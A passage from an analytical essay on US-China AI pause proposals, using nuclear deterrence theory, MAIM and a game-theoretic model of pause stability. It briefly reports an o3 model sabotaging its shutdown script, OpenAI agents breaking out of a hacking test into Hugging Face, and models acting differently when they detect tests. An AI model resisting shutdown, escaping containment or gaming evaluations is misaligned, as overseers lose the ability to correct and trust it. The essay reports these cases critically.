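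China's response to American chip controls suggests that it would keep developing AI even if the United States held back. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, points out in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of Washington tightening its controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. This is good evidence that Chinese firms build their own chips when they are cut off. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to American restraint, which would remove one of their reasons to hurry.

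Chinese officials responded coldly to Amodei within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesman as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had given them some provocation. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that the essay also described Chinese leadership in AI as a serious threat to America and everyone else, and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. A Chinese reader could easily take the essay as a proposal that everyone slow down while America stays ahead.

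The spokesman was more forthcoming the next day, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it (transcript in 新浪网, *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论*, 2026). He also mentioned a new Chinese AI safety framework, published the day before. Chinese agencies can hardly have written it in two days, so it was not a response to Amodei. The spokesman did not offer to slow anything down on either day.

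Brown and Deutch's claim that the leader's example makes no difference is therefore wrong for AI developers, but its effect on them is a poor reason for America to stop alone. America could avoid this problem by declaring that it will stop only if China does too. American companies would then carry on until there was a deal, so the declaration would not affect Chinese developers in the meantime. It would have to influence the Chinese government, and Brown and Deutch's doubts about declarations still look reasonable there.

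### When can a leader reassure its rivals?

A declaration might also make a rival less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes the case for this kind of reassurance. It warns that if China or Russia expected AI to give the United States a decisive advantage, enough to get its way on everything indefinitely, either country might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The paper examines how the United States could convince such rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here means a promise about how to use powerful AI. The paper does not cover refraining from building it, but its analysis applies to promises of both kinds.

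A promise of this kind has two weaknesses. The leading state makes it while other states can still punish cheating, but would have to keep it after they no longer can. Its intentions may also change, because a new president may want different things or the current one may find that domination has become possible.

Patell and Guest adapt a model from the study of war. The leader, which may be aggressive or restrained, accepts a penalty for breaking its promise not to dominate. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader will keep its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. If it values domination at 100 and its reputation at 30, it will break its promise. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because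 a leader that has spent 30 still gains 100 by dominating, and an aggressive one will willingly spend the 30 to avoid being attacked before it is ready.

They think a deposit could work better, because the leader loses it only by misbehaving. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia are based on the same idea. But AI may make the leader so rich that a deposit which looks enormous today would seem trivial later.

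Their more hopeful point is that real governments are uncertain, so American promises can prevent an attack without being fully convincing. Suppose that a war would do China 20 units of harm and American domination would do it 100. China gains by attacking only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States will get one, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it, the combined chance is 32 percent and China attacks. If American promises lower China's estimate of the chance of use from 50 to 30 percent, the combined chance falls to about 19 percent and China holds back.

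By this reasoning, a declaration that America wants a mutual halt has some value, but not much. Diplomats can make it without giving anything up, and an aggressive government would make it too. Patell and Guest suggest ways to make such a declaration more credible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, or requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. These measures are sensible but modest, and a president who expected to dominate the world could probably get round them.

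Their analysis supports a joint limit on development more strongly than it supports any promise about use. If both countries stop before either has a decisive lead, each can still punish the other for cheating, so neither has to trust a rival it can no longer punish. However, a limit is no easier to verify than a promise about use. To be sure that the United States has no dangerous AI, China would have to know that the American systems it can see are harmless and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden systems requires tracking computing power, as the 2025 draft agreement proposes.

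They also report that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. This may help explain why China's foreign ministry answered a company's chief executive. It also means that a president who wants to reassure Beijing has to worry about what American companies say.

### Would the goal itself do harm?

Brown and Deutch also said that declaring zero would damage the American deterrent. For AI, the equivalent might be the safety work that companies and governments are already doing. Brown complained that the Kellogg-Briand Pact's grand promise became a substitute for difficult actions, and the same complaint would apply to AI if talk of a pause took attention away from tests, incident reports and security.

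There was no sign of this in the autumn of 2026. Altman and Amodei both asked the UN Security Council for small practical measures on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what each country's AI can do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that by 26 September the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve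 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The call to slow down evidently did not prevent smaller steps, though it may not have caused any of them. Governments were already alarmed because OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called the Security Council meeting because of that break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic.

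The goal might also leave America worse placed if no agreement came or if one failed. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, makes this argument about treaties and advises talking to Beijing but signing nothing. Its main cautionary example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the others had spent years designing their navies around the treaty's limits.

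The history is less discouraging than that. Japan had to give two years' notice to withdraw, so the limits held until the end of 1936. Until then, Japan could have only three tons of battleship for every five American tons. The limits restrained the country that later attacked, and the United States, with far more shipyards and steel, outbuilt it during the war. R Street is more persuasive when it argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do and lawful research looks the same as forbidden research. The 2025 draft uses chips and training operations as its measures. Inspectors can count both, but unlike a ton of steel, each operation yields more every year as methods improve.

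These are dangers of a treaty. A government that only declares the goal has given up nothing yet, though it might still lose something. Tertrais feared that a country pledged to abolish its weapons would struggle to staff its laboratories. AI companies could be more vulnerable than weapons laboratories, because private investors pay for much of their work and expect profits from the next model. If investors believed that a halt was coming, some would leave. A government could limit the damage by keeping its chip controls and letting its companies continue until a deal was signed. Amodei's essay similarly combined a slower pace with continued chip controls. But as Beijing's reply shows, the better America protects its fallback position, the less its rival believes that it means to stop. Obama accepted a similar difficulty when he promised to seek zero and keep an effective arsenal.

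Dodge and Hochberg, who wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, think AI restraint gives China a pretext. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the law, and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules in its own favour. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and to move "as quickly as possible".

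Dodge and Hochberg are right that a follower has more to gain from a freeze than a leader does, and that Chinese courts and newspapers would not expose a cheating government. But in September 2026, three of the most important people in American AI had just endorsed a slower pace. If China mainly wanted to slow America down, its foreign ministry had good reason to praise them, but it complained of fear-mongering instead. Trump, meanwhile, said that only China was pleased by what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. China does want global rules, and Xi has gained some credit for saying so. In November he called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That credit depends on America refusing, so an American offer to negotiate would put more pressure on Beijing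 than a refusal does.

Dodge and Hochberg's own objections also apply to the alternative they propose. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet denying it to China requires American officials to keep track of it. By their own account, this is going badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. If officials could learn to enforce the restrictions properly, as Dodge and Hochberg hope, some of the same methods would help to verify a treaty.

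More seriously, they describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI is developing "a mind of its own", yet they still recommend speed. If nobody can reliably control the most capable systems, a country does not become safer by building them first. Their recommendation makes sense only if the control problem can be solved quickly, and they do not argue that it can.

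Brown and Deutch's objection about harm applies well to a country that stops alone, but it is weak against a country that announces what it would do if its rival did the same.

### Can shared danger take the place of trust?

France held that disarmament must wait for a safer world. Amir makes the same kind of argument about AI. He objects even to a sensible version of the pause, one that applies only to the most capable systems and begins when they cross agreed thresholds. Each country, he writes, must still slow down today without knowing whether its rival already has. Inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a row of centrifuges. He concludes that a pause needs trust, which is "precisely what is missing".

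He prefers restraints that benefit each country regardless of what the others do. His examples are a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, and a direct line between the major powers for crises in which an automated system raises an alarm. Both are worth having, and the events of autumn 2026 suggest that governments can agree on such measures, but neither would do anything about superintelligence. The rule on lethal force is also less self-enforcing than he thinks. A commander whose drones wait for a human decision may lose to one whose drones do not, so the first commander too will want to know what the enemy is doing.

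Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the two countries have to talk because they are competing so hard, since terrorists with AI, accidental escalation and AI that pursues its own aims threaten both. His own experience shows how slow such talks can be. Biden and Xi's November 2024 declaration that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone disagrees with it. Sullivan also grants that AI is harder to verify than missiles, and he asks for sustained talks on risk, not for a halt.

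Two governments that dislike and distrust each other may both want an agreement if they are frightened enough of the alternative, but fear gives neither a reason to believe that the other is complying. A Chinese leader who thinks superintelligence would destroy everyone gains nothing by stopping while the Americans continue, because he would face the same danger and his country would be weaker.

Washington and Moscow solved that problem in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They did not trust each other, but each had instruments that could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left underground tests out of the treaty, largely because they could not agree on inspections. R Street praises the hotline between the two capitals as a better model than arms control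 treaties, but the same governments set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August.

France's argument that political conditions must come first is therefore too strong for AI. The United States and China need to fear the same thing and be able to check on each other, but they don't need to settle Taiwan or become friends. They don't clearly fear the same thing now. In September, Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause.

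Waiting is also riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons. France could put off disarmament for decades because its submarines continued to deter attack and the danger it faced stayed roughly the same. If governments put off limits on AI until relations improve, developers will keep training stronger models, and the models those limits were meant to prevent may already exist by then.

### What would France say to a Chinese-American freeze?

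France took part in the nuclear debate as a state that had the weapon, but in AI it would be one of the states that the two leaders, the United States and China, ask to stop. Under the 2025 draft, no French company could train a model large enough to compete with the best American and Chinese models already in use, and the United States and China would hold the vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line between the nuclear states and the rest, but it counted France as a nuclear state.

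No government appears to have said publicly how it would respond to such a bargain, but French leaders have said enough to support a guess. 凤凰网's *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术的消费者* (2026) reports that Macron told a conference in Paris on 3 December 2026 that Europe had to compete in AI if it did not want to be merely a consumer of American or Chinese technology. The day before, he had hosted sixteen countries at a meeting where the French developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML announced plans to build European computing infrastructure for AI. De Gaulle reasoned the same way about relying on American missiles, so a French president who shares his view is unlikely to want to depend permanently on American AI models.

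France does not oppose limits on AI in principle. Its foreign minister, Barrot, told the Security Council that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Making AI progress wait for safety nearly reverses France's position on nuclear weapons, which is that limits must wait until the world is safe. But Barrot wanted countries to write the rules together at the United Nations. When leaders from more than twenty countries called that same week for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In November the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) asked for AI that is both safe and "widely available to all", which a freeze imposed by two countries would hardly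 provide.

Others would object too. Russia's representative told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. China has said that a few countries or companies cannot produce a workable solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, so it would have to explain any private deal it then made with Washington. Amir expects less from countries such as Australia, but thinks they could draft rules that the two rivals would be too suspicious to accept from each other. That would be useful, but a country that drafts the rules will expect some say in their content.

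The best reply to France is that it would lose its independence if superintelligence built in California or Hangzhou escaped control, and that a French project good enough to compete would add another place where this could happen. That is a persuasive argument for stopping the race, but it does not explain why France should accept third place permanently. Non-nuclear states heard a similar argument in 1968 and agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and many now feel cheated of the disarmament.

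This French objection applies to AI better than any in Brown and Deutch, and the two leading powers could not safely ignore it. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so Washington and Beijing would need Dutch cooperation to control the supply. Europeans could use this leverage to ask for guaranteed access to the strongest models that the agreement allows, a date for reviewing the limits, and a seat on the Executive Council. A veto attached to that seat, however, would make it harder to adjust the limits as methods improve.

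## Does advanced AI keep the peace as nuclear weapons are said to?

Brown, Deutch and the French government objected to announcing nuclear zero or hurrying towards it. Waltz objected to zero itself because he thought nuclear weapons stop great powers from fighting. His argument counts against AI restraint only if the most capable AI also keeps the peace, or would do so once several powers had it.

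In his theory, nuclear weapons prevent war because they meet four conditions. The damage they threaten is certain to be unbearable, and a state can still inflict it after being struck first. Leaders everywhere understand this. Finally, simply having the weapons makes a state safer, so it doesn't need to use them.

### Waltz's conditions applied to AI

A leader who thinks of attacking a nuclear state knows what one warhead would do to his capital, but nobody can say what a superintelligence would do to it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition. A leader can picture how an AI system might help its owner spread a disease or shut down a power grid. But nuclear weapons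 already let a state do worse, so AI would add little to deterrence between nuclear powers.

AI is also harder to protect from a first strike than nuclear weapons. Submarines can hide, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centres that train the leading models are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. A government could keep spare copies of a model in a vault, but it would need thousands of working chips to run them. The country in second place may also get little deterrence from its AI. Waltz thought that a few Chinese missiles could deter a Soviet Union that had thousands, but an AI system that is a year behind might be unable to get past its rival's defences.

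Leaders do not agree about what AI can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, which is how Waltz explained 1914. Cold War theory can still help them think about mutual vulnerability and escalation, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues, but it does not reveal what a rival's AI can do.

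Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, also thinks uncertainty is the main danger. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because governments would spend less time guessing. That would help if AI reached a final form that everyone could examine, but governments have to keep guessing while systems keep improving, and those in a race have reason to hide their progress.

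Fearon suggests that AI might discourage attacks by creating uncertainty. If both sides can use AI to get into each other's military networks, neither commander can be sure that his own systems will work, and each may hesitate to start a complicated attack. This is plausible, but it depends on the two sides being about equally good at getting into each other's networks.

AI fails Waltz's last condition most clearly. A warhead can deter for thirty years without leaving its silo, but a government has to run an AI model to get anything from it. A running model can design weapons, look for flaws in other countries' software and help build its own successor. The owner's advantage may therefore grow every month, so a rival has no stable arsenal to compare with its own.

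### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

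Suppose an American company is about to hand its research over to thousands of AIs that will build the next generation of AI without human help. China's leaders fear that the result would let the United States dominate them, or would escape everyone's control. Chinese spies would watch the project, and Beijing would warn Washington to stop it. If Washington refused, Chinese agents would corrupt the training run. If that failed, China would openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. American leaders can foresee this, so they never let the company begin, and China holds back from a similar project for the same reason. To make this standoff more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

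MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Waltz's argument relied on states having a weapon, but MAIM is meant to stop anyone from making one. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Waltz thought that preventive strikes of that kind rarely achieve much.

MAIM's critics doubt that governments could detect a bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which apparently surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. He also imagines the opposite mistake: China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotages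 it. Worse, each side may attack first because it expects the other to make such a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but being wrong will harm a government more if it has promised to act on its suspicions.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a bid. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the threshold. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that developers will approach it in small steps, none of which will seem to justify a war. They seem to be doing so already, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most forecasts, rivals would have months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a threshold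 can work without being exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with one. But a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while a foreign government may not know whether people still direct a laboratory's research.

Inspections would help, and the MAIM paper expects governments to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it can detect only through inspections. He recommends much earlier thresholds, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. The 2025 draft agreement, which he helped write, took that approach.

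Sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Engineers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them.

The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its superintelligence project, because it ends up without superintelligence whether it stops or a rival destroys the project. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, racing is worth 20 minus 10, or 10, while stopping is worth zero. Stopping is better only if sabotage succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. By contrast, a Soviet leader who seized West Berlin would have risked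 losing Moscow, which he would have kept by not attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it only makes the race slower and more expensive and shows who is determined to run it. They may be right, but that is a much smaller benefit than Waltz claimed for nuclear weapons.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including attacks that are unmistakable and retaliatory forces that survive them. They judge that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja fairly object that some of these features concern retaliation, which MAIM doesn't need because sabotage can wreck a project even if nobody knows who did it.

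But Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the target can deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would not take China's threat of sabotage very seriously.

Better security at AI laboratories would make deterrence by sabotage less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. If laboratories became very hard to spy on or hack, only threats of missile strikes would be left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls dangerously unstable. Yet laboratories need good security to keep criminals from stealing their models.

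MAIM plausibly describes what frightened governments might do, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja nearly concede this when they call its tools the "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce. With inspections and an early, visible threshold, sabotage would become the penalty for breaking a treaty, as it is in the 2025 draft.

### Would a race lead to preventive attack?

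States have sometimes gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to become too strong. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would tempt a state to do this over AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the temptation depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Karl Mueller argues similarly in the RAND collection that a nuclear-armed government may attack if it thinks an enemy will soon be able to disarm it with a strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

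There are good reasons to think an attack is unlikely for now. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans go first, copy the results and put them to better use, in which case bombing American laboratories would be self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and an intelligence explosion plainly under way might frighten leaders at least as much. Data centres can also be attacked. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a wider conflict and not to slow AI research.

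To get an agreement, people who want AI restraint have to persuade governments that superintelligence would be decisive or deadly. But a government that is persuaded and cannot get an agreement has a stronger motive to attack. The warning is still worth giving, since leaders may reach the same belief on their own, but it is safer if it comes with a workable offer of inspections.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

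The fear of AI dominance rests largely on the idea that superintelligence could cancel a rival's second-strike capability. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post by one of MAIM's co-authors, calls this "a high bar" but argues that there are several ways to clear it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, described three ways a state could do so: destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that remain.

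Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that tracking submarines and intercepting missiles on a large scale have been possible but too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers may find one as deep as 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow it. If AI did most of the engineering, a leading state might build enough of all three, along with thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

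The argument depends on shaky estimates of how far costs would fall. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. But in his figures for two rocket companies, research and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending, so even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. He expects further savings on parts, because a device for orienting a satellite can sell for $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Even so, his example has the cost of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile it is meant to stop. He also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same, which is unlikely if its own AI is only months behind.

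Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain too uncertain to attempt. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of twelve submarines has only a 54 percent chance of destroying them all, if those chances are independent. At 99 percent each, about one attempt in nine would leave at least one submarine, which could destroy dozens of cities. The chances may not be independent, because a satellite network that works well could expose every submarine at once. But the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to trust a computer's estimate that the strike would work.

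The defender has cheap countermeasures too. It can build decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, which might preserve deterrence but would hardly make anyone safer.

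These answers could still fail if AI advances too quickly. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear powers have kept their deterrents because technology moved slowly enough for them to adapt, and that AI could take away that time. Fearon replies that even a brilliant design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions before it becomes a weapon. He seems right about the next few years, but the longer term is less certain. Long before a disarming strike was possible, a government that feared one might ready its missiles to launch at shorter notice.

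### What a follower of Waltz could support

Stopping the development of more capable AI would not remove a single warhead. Under either the 2025 draft or the early stages of Plan A, American, Chinese and Russian submarines would stay at sea, and any leader who thought of starting a great-power war would still have to think about losing his cities. Nuclear zero takes away the thing that Waltz believed keeps the peace, and AI restraint leaves it where it is. A person who accepts everything he wrote in 2010 can therefore support AI restraint without contradiction. (The last stage of Plan A is another matter, since governments would then hand control of nuclear missiles to AIs.)

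If Pimpale is right, someone who values nuclear deterrence has a reason to want limits on AI, because uncontrolled AI could destroy the deterrent that abolitionists only propose to give up. If Fearon is right, AI would not threaten the nuclear peace, so anyone who wanted restraint would need other grounds, such as the danger of losing control. But the usual argument for racing would also be weaker, because a country that reached superintelligence first still could not conquer a nuclear rival.

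Waltz's theory gives some reason to be wary of AI restraint. AI might help states hide and protect their nuclear forces, and a ban would delay that. Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The 2025 draft allows members to bomb a violator's data centres as a last resort, but if nuclear deterrence works as well as Waltz thought, nobody will bomb data centres in the United States or China. The two main parties would therefore be the hardest to punish.

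A cautious Waltzian might therefore prefer to prepare for advanced AI without limiting it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose roughly this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, however fast AI progresses. The United States could start without China's consent. But resilience against a rival does little to protect a country from its own AI, and a country can prepare for advanced AI while also limiting it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to MAIM's threats.

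Some people draw the opposite conclusion from Waltz's kind of reasoning and want advanced AI to spread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this view but reject it. Its supporters would sell chips to anyone and publish the best models, because they think controls concentrate power and AI helps defenders more than attackers. They could argue that if every major power had superintelligence, none could use it to dominate the rest, just as no nuclear state can safely invade another.

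Fearon's work gives this some support. He expects AI shared by several states to favour defence in conventional war, because better sensors and targeting most endanger troops crossing open ground. The case for spreading AI also addresses a real danger, since the worst case in most of this literature is one state getting far ahead.

A published model is worth more to a country with a hundred times as many chips, so giving everyone the model does not make countries equal. The model also would not stay with governments. Waltz could welcome the slow spread of nuclear weapons because only states could build them, and states have cities to lose. Fearon observes that if AI let anybody design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Deterrence would not stop a person who is willing to die or expects never to be found.

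The sensible part of the argument is that rough equality between the great powers is safer than a wide lead. An agreement could also provide that equality, by holding both sides at a level of AI capability they can already manage.

### Accidents

Sagan's main objection to Waltz was that imperfect people in imperfect organisations control nuclear weapons. The objection applies more strongly to AI, because an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) can do harm that nobody intended, whereas a warhead does nothing until somebody sets it off.

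In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and the evaluator METR on the break-in as evidence that AI systems pursuing reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Reward is the score developers use in training to teach a model what they want.

Waltz argued that states keep control of nuclear weapons because they have strong reasons to, but OpenAI also had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. Nobody died, and the break-in doesn't prove that a more capable system would escape permanently. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. That mistake would be even easier to make under MAIM, where each government expects the other to sabotage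 its computers.

RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Developers could learn from many small failures, an advantage over nuclear planners, who have to avoid the first large one. The lessons will be less reliable if later systems fail differently, and current models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Restraint would not have prevented the July break-in, since both proposals leave existing models in use, but it would give developers time to learn to contain agents like these before building stronger ones.

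## Would an AI pause end in a race to restart?

Developers would gain time to learn only if the pause lasted. Schelling expected nuclear abolition to end in a race to rearm, and two countries that had stopped developing AI might similarly fear that the other would restart first. The danger would depend on how fast each could resume, what it could hide, and what it would gain by getting ahead.

A country could resume AI development quickly because both the 2025 draft agreement and Plan A leave AI chips installed, whereas nuclear abolition dismantles the weapons. A government that expelled the inspectors could exceed the draft's training limit within hours. Under Plan A, its researchers would also have kept their skills, since they would have worked throughout the pause.

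Winning a race to restart AI training would at first give a state less than winning a race to rebuild the bomb. In Schelling's scenario, the winner has a weapon on the day it finishes and can demand surrender. A state that restarts AI training first would have only a somewhat better model, which it would have to use to build better ones until it had a decisive advantage. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. A rival that noticed the restart within weeks could resume too and stay close. But the more chips a country has when it restarts, the shorter that interval becomes.

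### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how growing stocks of chips would affect a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind.

In Gan's model, if the leader halts alone, the follower takes longer to catch up than its starting pace would suggest, because much of its progress comes from copying. Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and advancing at 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. By Gan's formula, the follower needs about 12 months to close the gap, rather than the 6 it would need at a constant 5 points a month. In his main example, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

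During an agreed pause, neither country advances, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day, but does research twice as fast.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the halted leader |
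|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would miss this change. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other stays paused, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

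The less time the follower needs to catch up, the harder inspectors have to search to keep the chance at 32 percent. Searching harder costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's prices, cooperation is possible only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months, which it does until month 18.9 of the pause. By month 24 each country would have only 0.70 left after paying for enough monitoring, so both would rather race.

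| Change to the example | The agreement can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

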